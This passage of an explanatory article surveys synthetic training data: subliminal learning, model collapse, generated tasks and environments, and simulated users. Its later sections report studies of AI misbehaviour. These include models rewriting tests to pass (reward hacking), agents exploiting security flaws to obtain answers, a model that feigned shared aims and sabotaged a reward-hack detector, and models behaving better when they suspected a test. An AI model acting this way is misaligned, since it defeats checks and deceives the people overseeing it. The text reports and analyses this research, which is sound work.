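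Later experiments broadly confirm the effect but find it uneven. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained each student on 10,000 number lists. Qwen2.5-7B students named Donald Trump as their favourite politician in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for the control. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though more weakly than numbers. However, students trained on numbers from an elephant-loving teacher named elephants less often than the control did, and a Mistral model showed almost no effect. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similarly uneven transfer in models that read images. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference close but not identical to the teacher's.

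The sharpest dispute is about the training method. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank sets how many independent directions the addition can use. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. Before training, a student named wolves in 9% of answers. After training with Qwen's standard opening instruction, it named them in 50% of answers when that instruction was present and 13% when it was absent. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning was too fragile to carry traits reliably.

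Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the peak at middle ranks to using one learning rate for all ranks. After they tuned the rate for each rank, the smallest additions transferred the most. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, the latter also acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a small set many times had much less effect than adding new lists. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few free weights, or too many examples to memorise, has to find one simple change that explains all the data a little, and that the love of cats is such a change.

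The claim that LoRA causes the effect does not hold up, but no one seems to have similarly challenged the finding that it depends on context. The amount of data is more worrying. Full training looked safe on small datasets, but developers who distil a model at scale use large ones, and OpenThoughts 3 alone has more than twice as many prompts as Feng and colleagues needed.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits that might matter more in an airline's agent than a fondness for cats. One teacher learned to count letters in lists of words and then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers raised its counting score from 27% to 60%, compared with the teacher's 95%. Another teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts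 with women's names and on none with men's names. A third teacher, steered to cheat in a chess environment, wrote 100,000 number lists. Students trained on those lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the model without that training. Steering vectors could not fully reproduce the letter counting, so Blank and colleagues' explanation is probably incomplete.

In the chess test and the main French test, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone. The student also learned from these probabilities in the most demanding test, where it had to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs when it trained on probabilities and none when it trained on text. This is a reason for caution with any distillation that uses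 probabilities, including on-policy distillation, which Dubiński and colleagues did not test.

Reading the data offers little protection. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers of a teacher with a preference for pandas from those of a control, and it scored 0.53 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Knowing which model wrote the data helps more, because the effect is by far the strongest between models with the same base. Transfer across different bases does occur, but Feng and colleagues found it weak for number lists. In a related experiment, teachers answered ordinary instructions, and preferences did pass between different models. Follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in the text, which people and judges could often spot.

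### Model collapse

Distillation usually involves one teacher and one student. If students become teachers, and each generation learns only from the one before, small losses can add up. Shumailov and colleagues called the result model collapse, and their 2024 paper in *Nature* made the term widely known.

The simplest version involves no language at all. Take a bell curve with variance σ², draw M samples from it, fit a new bell curve to the samples, draw M samples from the new curve, and continue. Samples lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one, so the variance measured around that average comes out too small by a factor of 1 − 1/M on average. After n generations,

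expected variance = (1 − 1/M)ⁿ σ²

With 100 samples and 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. The typical run keeps only about 13%, because a few runs with large variance pull up the average. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance at 100%, but the typical run still falls to about 36% after 100 generations. Repeated multiplication by random factors has this effect even when the factors average one. For example, a gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% leaves 75% of the starting value.

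When language models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare content disappears first. Suppose one in a hundred customers who email an airline writes about a damaged wheelchair. The probability that a random sample of 100 emails contains no such message is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model fitted to a sample without one has no examples of the complaint, and if it never writes one, later models trained only on its output won't either.

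Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later generation on the output of the one before. The ninth generation continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The researchers distinguish an early stage, in which the model loses rare content, from a late one, in which it confuses concepts and loses most of its variety. The early stage is easy to miss, because overall performance can appear to improve while the model gets worse on unusual cases.

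In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) objected to the assumption that each generation discards all earlier data, including the human data. If developers instead keep everything and add each generation's output, the error stays bounded. For linear regression, they proved that the error rises in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaces old, but stays below about 1.64 times its first-generation value when data accumulates. The bell curve behaves in the same way. By generation k there are 100 × k samples, of which only 100 are new, and the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(100k²) instead of 0.99. Over endless generations, about 98% of the variance remains.

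This settles the narrow question but leaves open what happens when the accumulated text exceeds the training budget. Developers then train on a sample of it, and the share of human text in that sample falls with each generation unless they deliberately maintain it.

Since then, researchers have disagreed as much about what the term means as about the facts. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions, some of them in conflict, and argued that many predictions of disaster rest on unrealistic conditions. Collapse can mean that error grows without limit, that variety shrinks to nothing, that rare content disappears, or that extra data no longer helps. The accumulating bell curve avoids the first two, but a pile of emails that started without the wheelchair complaint will never include it. Popular usage is even looser. Around April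 2026, ChatGPT began to mention goblins so often that users noticed, and some commentators called this model collapse. But reinforcement learning can also make a model overuse a few expressions, without any synthetic text in the training data.

Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry". He thinks it happens when models train on their own unfiltered, repetitive output, and that developers largely avoid it by mixing in human data, using several teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. OpenAI's experience supports his view, since its models write training material for their successors, which have kept getting more capable. The results of Kang and colleagues also support it. They found that making one-third of the data rephrased text helped most at larger data budgets, where any harm should have had the most time to build up. However, their experiments cover only one generation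 of models, and rephrased text still carries content written by humans.

The best current argument against Lambert is that synthetic data can stop a model from improving, not that it will make the model produce gibberish. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob and colleagues, analyses regression in which a fixed share of the training data comes from an imperfect model. Random noise averages out as the dataset grows, but the imperfect model's systematic errors do not, because the synthetic share stays the same. Beyond a certain size, more data stops reducing the error, even when that share is as low as 1%. The bound that Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved does not answer this argument, because it only keeps the error under a ceiling, and developers pay for more data expecting the error to fall.

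It is uncertain how well regression predicts the behaviour of language models, and a good filter might remove the systematic errors that cause the result. But Lambert's remedies work best on data whose origin the developer knows, and model-written pages in a web crawl are not labelled. A quality filter can also make the early stage of collapse worse if it gives unusual text low scores. Catastrophic collapse therefore looks avoidable with methods developers already use, but a slow loss of rare content is still possible. Average scores would not reveal that loss, so the airline would find it only by testing its agent on cases such as damaged wheelchairs.

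## Generated problems and scenarios

A language model can invent a problem for the model in training to solve. For an airline's agent, it might invent a passenger who missed her connection, the fare rules that apply to her and a program that checks the refund. The agent then attempts the task, and the program's results determine which attempts training makes more likely. An error in the program therefore matters far more than clumsy wording in the task, which the agent reads but isn't trained to imitate.

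### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

A very simple program can set an extremely hard problem and mark the answer correctly, even if it can't solve the problem itself. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product may take years.

Everyday tasks can have the same property. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, includes a generated task that asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou. No city, hotel, restaurant or attraction may appear twice, and the price of the second night's hotel determines what the traveller may spend that day and how good the restaurants must be. Finding an itinerary requires searching a huge number of combinations, but a short program can check a finished one with a few look-ups. DeepSeek tested several models on 50 of its generated tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp,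 the model it had used to write them, solved 12% on the first attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62%.

An author can also work backwards from the answer. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes building search questions from verified facts and the relations between them. The author picks one relation as the answer, keeps it out of every clue, and leaves the agent to find it by searching. The author has the answer from the start, even if it is no better at searching than the agent.

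A research report or a piece of advice usually has no such check, so developers have a judge score the attempt instead. *QUEST* (2026) describes research agents trained entirely on synthetic tasks, with each task's requirements arranged as a tree of rubric items.

### Growing tasks from seeds

In 2022 Wang, Kordi and colleagues introduced Self-Instruct, a method for generating a large set of tasks from a small one. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, showed GPT-3 eight at a time and asked for more. A program discarded any new instruction that overlapped too much with an existing one and added the rest to the pool of examples for later rounds. The pool grew to about 52,000 instructions. In a sample of 200, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% had an acceptable answer from GPT-3.

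Evol-Instruct, which Xu and colleagues introduced with their WizardLM models in 2023, makes existing tasks harder. A model rewrites a task to add a constraint or require more reasoning steps, and sometimes invents a new task on a rarer topic. "Refund a cancelled flight" might become "refund one leg of a return booking that the passenger paid for partly with points".

*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) applies the idea over 15 rounds to tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of the first round's tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 2.5% of the last round's. Partial credit also fell across nearly the whole range of tasks, which the paper presents as evidence of genuine difficulty. That may well be right, but the figures could look much the same if the tasks' instructions no longer matched their tests.

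### Taxonomies and personas

Tasks grown from seeds tend to cluster around the seeds. A taxonomy counters this by listing what a domain contains before anyone writes a task. Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, describe a system called Simula that needs only a short description of the dataset. For the airline, it would work roughly like this:

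1. A model proposes the ways in which refund cases differ, such as the reason for the refund and the type of ticket.
2. It expands each of these into a tree. Cancellations by the airline might split into weather, strikes and technical faults. The model makes several sets of suggestions for each branch, and a second call merges and corrects them.
3. It draws compatible entries from the trees (strike, basic ticket) and turns them into a short brief for one task.
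4. It makes a chosen share of the briefs more complex. In the experiments this was half.
5. It writes the tasks and checks each against its brief. If a task has a correct answer, the model is asked separately whether the proposed answer is right and whether it is wrong, because models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

Developers can use the trees to calculate coverage. If the trees allow 200 combinations, 100 tasks can cover at most half of them. With 800 tasks, developers can cover each combination four times, but it is then hard to make the four versions differ. Simula writes several briefs in one call to address this.

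Davidson and colleagues compared the generated trees with six that experts had made. On average, Simula's trees covered about three quarters of the experts' entries, versus about half when the model wrote each tree without the extra suggestions and corrections. A missing branch matters more than a missing task because everything beneath the branch is missing too.

Davidson and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write up to 512,000 questions and answers for each of several subjects and fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on them. The full system almost always gave the best results, and a baseline that used only the top level of the trees improved least as the data grew. Because Gemini also wrote the answers, the experiment cannot isolate the value of better questions. The paper leaves reinforcement learning to future work.

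Personas are an easier way to add variety. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024), Ge and colleagues collected about a billion short descriptions of people and had a model write problems that each person might pose. But a lorry driver and a nurse can pose the same sum with different details, so personas vary a problem's setting more reliably than the skill it requires. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) ties coverage to material outside the generator. It starts with an inventory of concepts, expands it into detailed scientific topics, and retrieves documents on each topic before a model writes any tasks.

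### Puzzles written by a program

Some problems can be generated without a language model. In Countdown, a number puzzle, the solver must combine a few given numbers to reach a target, using each exactly once. A program might draw 3, 7, 8 and 25, combine them at random as 25 × 3 − 8 + 7, and set the target at 74. It doesn't need to keep this solution, because it can check any proposed expression by evaluating it. Building the target from the numbers guarantees that a solution exists, which a randomly drawn target might not have.

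Programs can write as many puzzles as developers want and make them harder by adding numbers, but each program covers very little. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski et al., 2025) collects more than a hundred such generators. Even a thousand would not teach an airline's agent how to deal with a vague complaint.

### Breaking working software

Programmers write tests for their own code, and these tests can also check a model's repairs. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) used them to turn 128 Python projects into 50,137 repair tasks. For each project, an agent installed the software and ran the tests, and a person confirmed the setup. The researchers then broke the code in several ways and kept only the changes that made a passing test fail. Each task has a known solution, which is the original code. A model wrote a bug report for the agent attempting the repair. The whole set cost $1,360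 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

| How the code was broken | Candidates that broke a test | Tasks kept | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several bugs combined | 96.9% | 10,092 | Not compared |
| A model inserts a bug on request | 56.0% | 17,887 | 5.7% |
| A program alters the code, for example by removing a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 | 8.6% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 8.8% |
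| A model undoes a past change to the project | 33.8% | 2,344 | 9.2% |

The last column gives the share of real programming issues in the SWE-bench Verified test that a small model solved after training. Each model trained by imitating the same number of successful repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The margins of error are nearly two points, so only the results for bugs inserted on request differ clearly from the others, and those bugs were the least useful. Bugs that a model makes while trying to write correct code seem to be better training material than bugs it inserts deliberately.

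Other developers start from the changes that programmers have proposed to public projects. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a system that draws on a million of these changes and has an agent write tests where the programmers wrote none. This greatly increases the supply of tasks, but the agent's tests don't come from someone who understood the original fault.

### Building whole environments

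Repair tasks can use real software as their environment, but an agent for travel or customer service needs databases and tools that outsiders usually cannot get, so DeepSeek had an agent build them. Given a category such as trip planning, the agent collects data from the web, stores it in a database and writes tools to query it, such as one that lists the hotels in a city. It then proposes a simple task and writes two Python functions. One solves the task using only the tools, without accessing the database directly, so another agent with the same tools could solve it too. The other checks the answer. If the check fails, the agent changes one function or the other until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder and repeats the process.

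DeepSeek kept only the tasks that DeepSeek-V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts. That left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments, a small part of the agent tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2*:

| Type of task | Number | Environment | Source of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Generated |
| Repairing code | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from existing material |
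| General tasks such as trip planning | 4,417 | Generated | Generated |

About 5% of the tasks are therefore entirely artificial. To test whether a model learns anything from these tasks that it can use elsewhere, DeepSeek trained a fine-tuned version of the model on them alone. Its scores rose substantially on three tests of tool use. Reinforcement learning on only code and search did not improve scores on those tests, which is good evidence that the model learned something from the generated environments that it had not learned from the real ones. It is less certain how much of this would carry over to an actual airline. One of the three tests, τ²-bench, uses simulated customers, and the finished model scored 96.2 on its telecom tasks but only 63.8 on its airline tasks.

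DeepSeek's tools are ordinary programs, but a language model can instead generate each tool's response. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys both designs. In a system called Simia, one model plays the user, the agent and the environment, and it has produced more than 90,000 steps of interaction without any real software. Such a simulator is quick to set up, but its responses can contradict earlier ones, for example by treating a refund it has already paid as unpaid. A program applies the same rules at every step, though some of those rules may be wrong. Li and colleagues cite accuracy of about 99% per step for models trained to simulate well-structured text environments. If errors were independent, only about 61% of 50-step interactions would be free of them (0.99⁵⁰).

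By September 2026 DeepSeek was training a model to write tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes rewarding the model for tasks that are both difficult and correct, a step towards a model that sets its own problems. The developers also copy the interfaces of tools that employees and partners use at work, and recreate cases where the model failed. They attribute essentially all of the gains from post-training to better data and environments, since they left the training algorithms unchanged.

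### Scenarios that train conduct

Developers also generate scenarios to train a model's behavior. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and a model had written roughly three quarters of them. Most companies have no large archive of such requests, and for some dangers nobody would want to wait for real requests to accumulate.

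A man might ask the airline's agent which flight his former wife is on, and the agent should refuse. But a model trained only on requests like his may learn to refuse anyone who asks about another passenger. The training set therefore also needs requests the agent should answer, such as a mother asking about the flight she booked for her ten-year-old. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) tests for this kind of unnecessary refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

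Dilemmas are harder to write. For example, a woman might ask the agent to change her father's booking because he is unconscious in hospital. She has no authority over the booking, but her reason may be true. A checker can confirm whether the agent changed the booking but not whether it should have, so a judge usually scores the reply against written principles. If every such story in the training data is a lie, the agent will learn to distrust these requests even when they are true.

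### Solvable tasks and correct checkers

A task can be impossible because it lacks necessary information or because its rules conflict. Developers usually test for this by requiring at least one successful attempt. But in DeepSeek's procedure, one agent writes both the solution and the checker, so a solution can pass even if the agent misread the task. In the Hangzhou example, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan if the hotel is expensive. If the agent applied that limit to each meal, its solution could include two 300-yuan meals and its checker would accept them. The printed task also puts a 500-yuan hotel in two price ranges with different rules, so a solver can give a defensible answer and still receive no reward.

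A checker that is too strict wastes good attempts. One that is too lenient is more dangerous, because the model can learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose that in 5% of the airline's tasks the checker reads only the status of the booking, and the agent can set this to "refunded" without sending any money. It does so in 90% of its attempts at those tasks, and it solves sound tasks 40% of the time. Then

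rewarded attempts from broken tasks = 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

rewarded attempts from sound tasks = 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.380

share from broken tasks = 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.380) ≈ 10.6%

The broken tasks' share of the rewards is about twice their share of the task set. If the agent solves only 10% of the sound tasks, the broken ones supply 32% of the rewards. Making tasks harder without repairing the checkers therefore increases the broken tasks' share of the rewards.

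With filtered fine-tuning, the agent would imitate the exploit in 10.6% of its training examples. In reinforcement learning, that share overstates the exploit's current effect, because a reward counts only by its distance from the task's average. When an exploit already works nine times in ten, another success is only 0.1 above average. Measured by the average size of these gaps, the broken tasks provide about 2% of the training signal at that point. They provided about 5% when the exploit worked half the time, so most of the damage happens while the exploit is still new.

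Neither of the usual filters reliably removes such tasks. An unsolvable task can meet the requirement of one success in 100 attempts if a model cheats on it once. A filter that discards tasks with very high success rates would catch the exploit only once the success rate reached 90%. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a more thorough routine, in which several agents attempt each new programming task and another agent checks the task and their attempts for errors and loopholes. DeepSeek inspects tasks again whenever it reuses them, which makes sense because a stronger model may find a loophole that earlier ones missed.

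The environment around the checker also needs protection. During training, DeepSeek's agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws and obtained answers from a server that supplies software packages.

### Measuring difficulty

A task's difficulty depends on the model attempting it, and reinforcement learning needs tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Eight attempts at a task will include both successes and failures more than 99% of the time if the model's success rate is 50%, 57% of the time if it is 90%, and rarely if it is close to zero. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could therefore learn little from the last round of recursive synthesis, though a stronger model might learn more.

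Measuring success rates takes a lot of compute, so developers also use indirect measures of difficulty that take less. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses the number of tool calls an agent needed to answer each generated research question, which averaged 11.2. But this count can overstate difficulty, because some agents make calls they don't need. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that its model often checks its own work repeatedly and runs out of context as a result.

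*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tries to measure a task's depth, meaning how many turns it requires. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54 of the paper's 105 generated command-line tasks, taking a median of 45 turns, while existing synthetic sets had medians of 5 to 9. Each task has several segments, which might have inflated the count, so the researchers merged the segments of 25 tasks into single instructions. Depth did not fall for 68% of those tasks. Each accepted task cost about $1.08 to generate.

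Davidson and colleagues had a model compare the difficulty of questions in small batches and combined the results into a ranking, which agreed with human ratings of mathematics problems. With 64,000 school mathematics problems, training on the more complex ones gave 10% higher accuracy than training on the simpler ones, but on law examinations, enlarging the dataset helped only when the questions were simpler. Gemini answered 57% of the law questions correctly, so training on its answers to the hardest ones probably taught the model mistakes. In reinforcement learning with a correct checker, Gemini's answers would not have mattered.

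### Coverage, near-duplicates and leaked tests

The usual measure of variety is the average distance between the tasks' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A low average suggests repetition but doesn't show what is missing. Measuring how much of a taxonomy the tasks cover does show this, although the result depends on the quality of the taxonomy. Davidson and colleagues found that real datasets almost always covered less of the taxonomies in their study than Simula's data did. The comparison favored Simula because a model had created the taxonomies and then written Simula's tasks from them.

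Near-duplicates can make a set look larger than it is. The 50,137 tasks in *SWE-smith* include 2,277 from the pandas software library, and an agent that knows that code may solve many of them with the same knowledge. Yang and colleagues also found that too many repairs of the same easy bugs made the student model worse, so they allowed at most three repairs per task.

Copies of test questions are a more serious problem because they make a model look better than it is. A generator may have been trained on a public test and reproduce its questions without anybody intending it. Davidson and colleagues checked for this by comparing runs of 13 consecutive words or tokens. They divided the number of runs that a generated item shared with a test question by the number of distinct runs in the two texts combined, and used a threshold of 0.8 for removing the item. Taken literally, this catches only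 close copies. If a copy of a 60-word question differs by one word in the middle, 13 of its 48 runs change, the score drops to 35/61, or 0.57, and the copy is kept. Yang and colleagues used a blunter method and excluded all 12 software projects that appear in SWE-bench.

Answers can also leak into the task. A copy of a software project often contains its later history, including the fix the agent is supposed to work out, so the system in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* removes that history before the agent starts.

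### What models learn from broken checkers

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how much cheating in the training data it takes to make a model cheat. They gave models a Countdown puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them edit both. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test so that it always passed. The researchers kept the original puzzle, so they could tell which the model had done.

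When researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had cheated, and the filter missed them because it relied on the same test they had cheated on. After fine-tuning on this set, several models that had not cheated before began to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated in over 96% of its attempts, while Llama 3.1-8B hardly ever did. The cheating also carried over to other programming tasks. The 10.6% in the airline example is nearly nine times the share of cheating attempts in this fine-tuning set.

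A model that learns an exploit might also learn to misbehave in other settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They used synthetic documents or instructions to tell a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on environments from Claude's real training that they knew to be exploitable. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to pretend to share its developers' aims and to cooperate with fictional criminals. When asked to work on the research project's own code, it tried in 12% of attempts to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking.

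Ordinary safety training improved the model's behaviour in chats, but misconduct persisted in agent tasks. Preventing the cheating or making the safety training more varied worked better. Another remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. The researchers argue that a model with permission to cheat has no reason to connect cheating with wrongdoing in general. In a separate study, Anthropic found that repeated passes over the same data sometimes weakened the effect of inoculation prompting.

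The study shows that a faulty checker can damage more than a model's programming ability. But the researchers chose environments because they had loopholes, so the study does not estimate how many broken tasks a large, mostly sound set can contain before training on it causes this damage. It also did not compare generated tasks with human-written ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes related experiments in which models trained on harmless forms of cheating then found new ways to cheat and, in some cases, misbehaved more widely.

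Training a model's character before reinforcement learning does not seem to be enough to prevent cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-20b character training, then reinforcement learning in exploitable programming environments. The paper measured cheating with tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or by writing a special case for the test. The model still cheated despite its character training.

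Capable models still attempt such exploits. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight frontier models on 20 programming tasks and found attempts on 18 of them. More models tended to make attempts on the harder tasks. Some of the counted attempts are debatable. In one task, the detector flagged models for inspecting the system's build configuration, which was part of the repair they were asked to make.

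### Models that recognise artificial scenarios

A model can also learn to notice that a situation is artificial. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to follow written principles against covert actions, such as withholding information that matters to a task. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and during one reinforcement learning run the rate of these remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%.

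If models' good behavior depends on recognizing a test, some of that improvement will disappear in real use. To check this, the researchers altered the models' reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning included remarks about being tested and more common when it didn't. Later results are less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open models. It also cites evidence that models can behave more safely because of what they learned about tests in training, even when they never mention being tested, an effect that counting remarks would miss.

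The rise to 20.6% does not show that generated tasks caused the awareness, because the researchers did not train a second model on real tasks for comparison. They also counted only what the model wrote, and a model can start mentioning a suspicion more often without becoming more suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures the two separately by counting spontaneous remarks and by asking models to distinguish test scenarios from records of real use. Developers could apply the second method to their training tasks by mixing the airline's invented refund cases with real ones and asking the model which are which. If the model can tell them apart, it could also learn to treat real passengers differently from invented ones.

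## Simulated users

In reinforcement learning, a language model usually plays the passengers in the airline's invented refund cases. Training normally excludes this simulated user's messages from the loss, but they still determine which situations the agent practises.

If cₜ is the conversation up to turn t, u a message from the user and a a reply from the agent, then

P(conversation) = Πₜ P_user(uₜ₊₁ | cₜ) × P_agent(aₜ₊₁ | cₜ, uₜ₊₁)

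Training changes only P_agent. If P_user assigns almost no probability to angry or confused messages, the agent will rarely practise answering them, however many conversations the developers run. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that determines what follows each of the agent's actions. Li and colleagues group the user's reply with the web page that follows a click and the output that follows a command.

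A simulated user differs from a persona because its next message depends on what the agent has just written. A persona, such as "an impatient frequent flyer", is a line in a prompt that a model can use to write a task or shape a passenger's messages. Unlike the partner in self-play, a simulated user is usually a separate model with fixed weights.

### Role-players and models of real users

Most developers prompt a chatbot to act as the customer. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop, gives its simulated customer a goal and tells it to reveal information gradually and invent nothing. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that this customer ends the conversation only when it has reached its goal, so it can't give up and book with a rival. Developers have also begun to use such customers in reinforcement learning, according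 to *UserProxyBench* (2026). The customer wouldn't leave if an agent asked twelve tedious questions during this training, and the agent would earn less reward only if the reward counted questions.

The alternative is to train a model on what real users wrote. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, did this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. In effect they reversed the loss mask, so that the model learned to predict the user's messages and only read the assistant's. A conversation with K user messages gave K + 1 training examples, because the model also learned to produce an end marker after the last reply. Before each conversation, the model read a short summary of the user's aim, which lets developers steer it towards a task. The researchers kept these summaries vague because a model given every detail tends to repeat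 those details word for word. They trained on 343,951 conversations and named the larger of their two models UserLM-8B, for its 8 billion parameters.

They then compared it with GPT-4o playing a user:

| Test | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8B | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood that a person wrote the message, by an AI-text detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Stays in the user's role when the assistant asks it to answer its own question | 39% | 94% | Not measured |
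| Keeps its goal when the assistant suggests something else | 71% | 95% | Not measured |
| Ends the conversation where the real user did (F1 score out of 100) | 1 | 64 | Not applicable |

GPT-4o makes a poor simulated user because it was trained to be a good assistant, writing complete, tidy and accommodating text. When the assistant says it doesn't know something and asks the user for the answer, GPT-4o usually tries to help. Real users leave things out, repeat themselves and insist on what they came for. Simulated people also tend to be too knowledgeable. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work in which simulated participants answered more accurately than people and simulated pupils showed knowledge that a pupil would lack.

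An assistant's score can depend heavily on which model simulates the user. On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. They may be right, but they did not run the tasks with people. UserLM-8B conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements that weren't in the task. Part of the drop could therefore come from a small model's mistakes.

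### What a talkative simulator teaches

Suppose the airline trains its agent to rebook passengers after a cancellation. Some passengers have a requirement the agent can't guess, such as a meeting in Berlin at noon. A passenger who mentions it in her first message gets the right flight. If she doesn't, her message looks just like one from a passenger with no requirement, so the agent can discover it only by asking whether the new flight has to fit around anything. The reward is 1 for the right flight and 0 for the wrong one. The developers subtract 0.1 for a question because they don't want the agent to pester people.

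The simulated passenger states everything at once in 95% of conversations. Real passengers do so in 60%. The average rewards are:

| Agent's habit | With the simulator | With real passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Always asks | 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 |

An agent that asks with probability q earns an average reward of p + (0.9 − p)q, where p is the share of passengers who state everything. With the simulator, the reward falls by 0.05 per unit increase in q, so training pushes q down to zero. With real passengers, the reward would rise by 0.30 per unit increase in q.

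The finished agent never asks, and it puts 400 of every 1,000 real passengers on the wrong flight, when its developers expected 50. Its average reward is 0.30 lower than that of an agent that always asks. Testing with the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because the worse agent scores higher there.

The agent's habit changes at p = 0.9, where the two rewards are equal. A simulator that stated everything in 85% of conversations would still teach the agent to ask, despite being far from the real 60%, but one that did so in 91% would not. The size of a simulator's error therefore matters less here than whether the error changes which behaviour earns more.

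If incomplete messages contained some clue that information was missing, the best agent would ask for it only when it saw such a clue. The simulator would reward this too, but the agent could practice it in only one conversation in twenty.

### Training assistants against different simulators

In May 2026 Suh and colleagues measured how such differences affect a trained assistant. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changed only the simulator. All the simulators in the main comparison were built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Each conversation had at most five user messages, and two judge models scored it against the same rubric. The judges could see the user's goal, but the assistant had to infer it from the conversation.

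Three of the four simulators were role-players. The basic one had only a prompt, another opened with a real user's first message, and a third received random traits such as impatience. The fourth was fine-tuned on messages from WildChat users.

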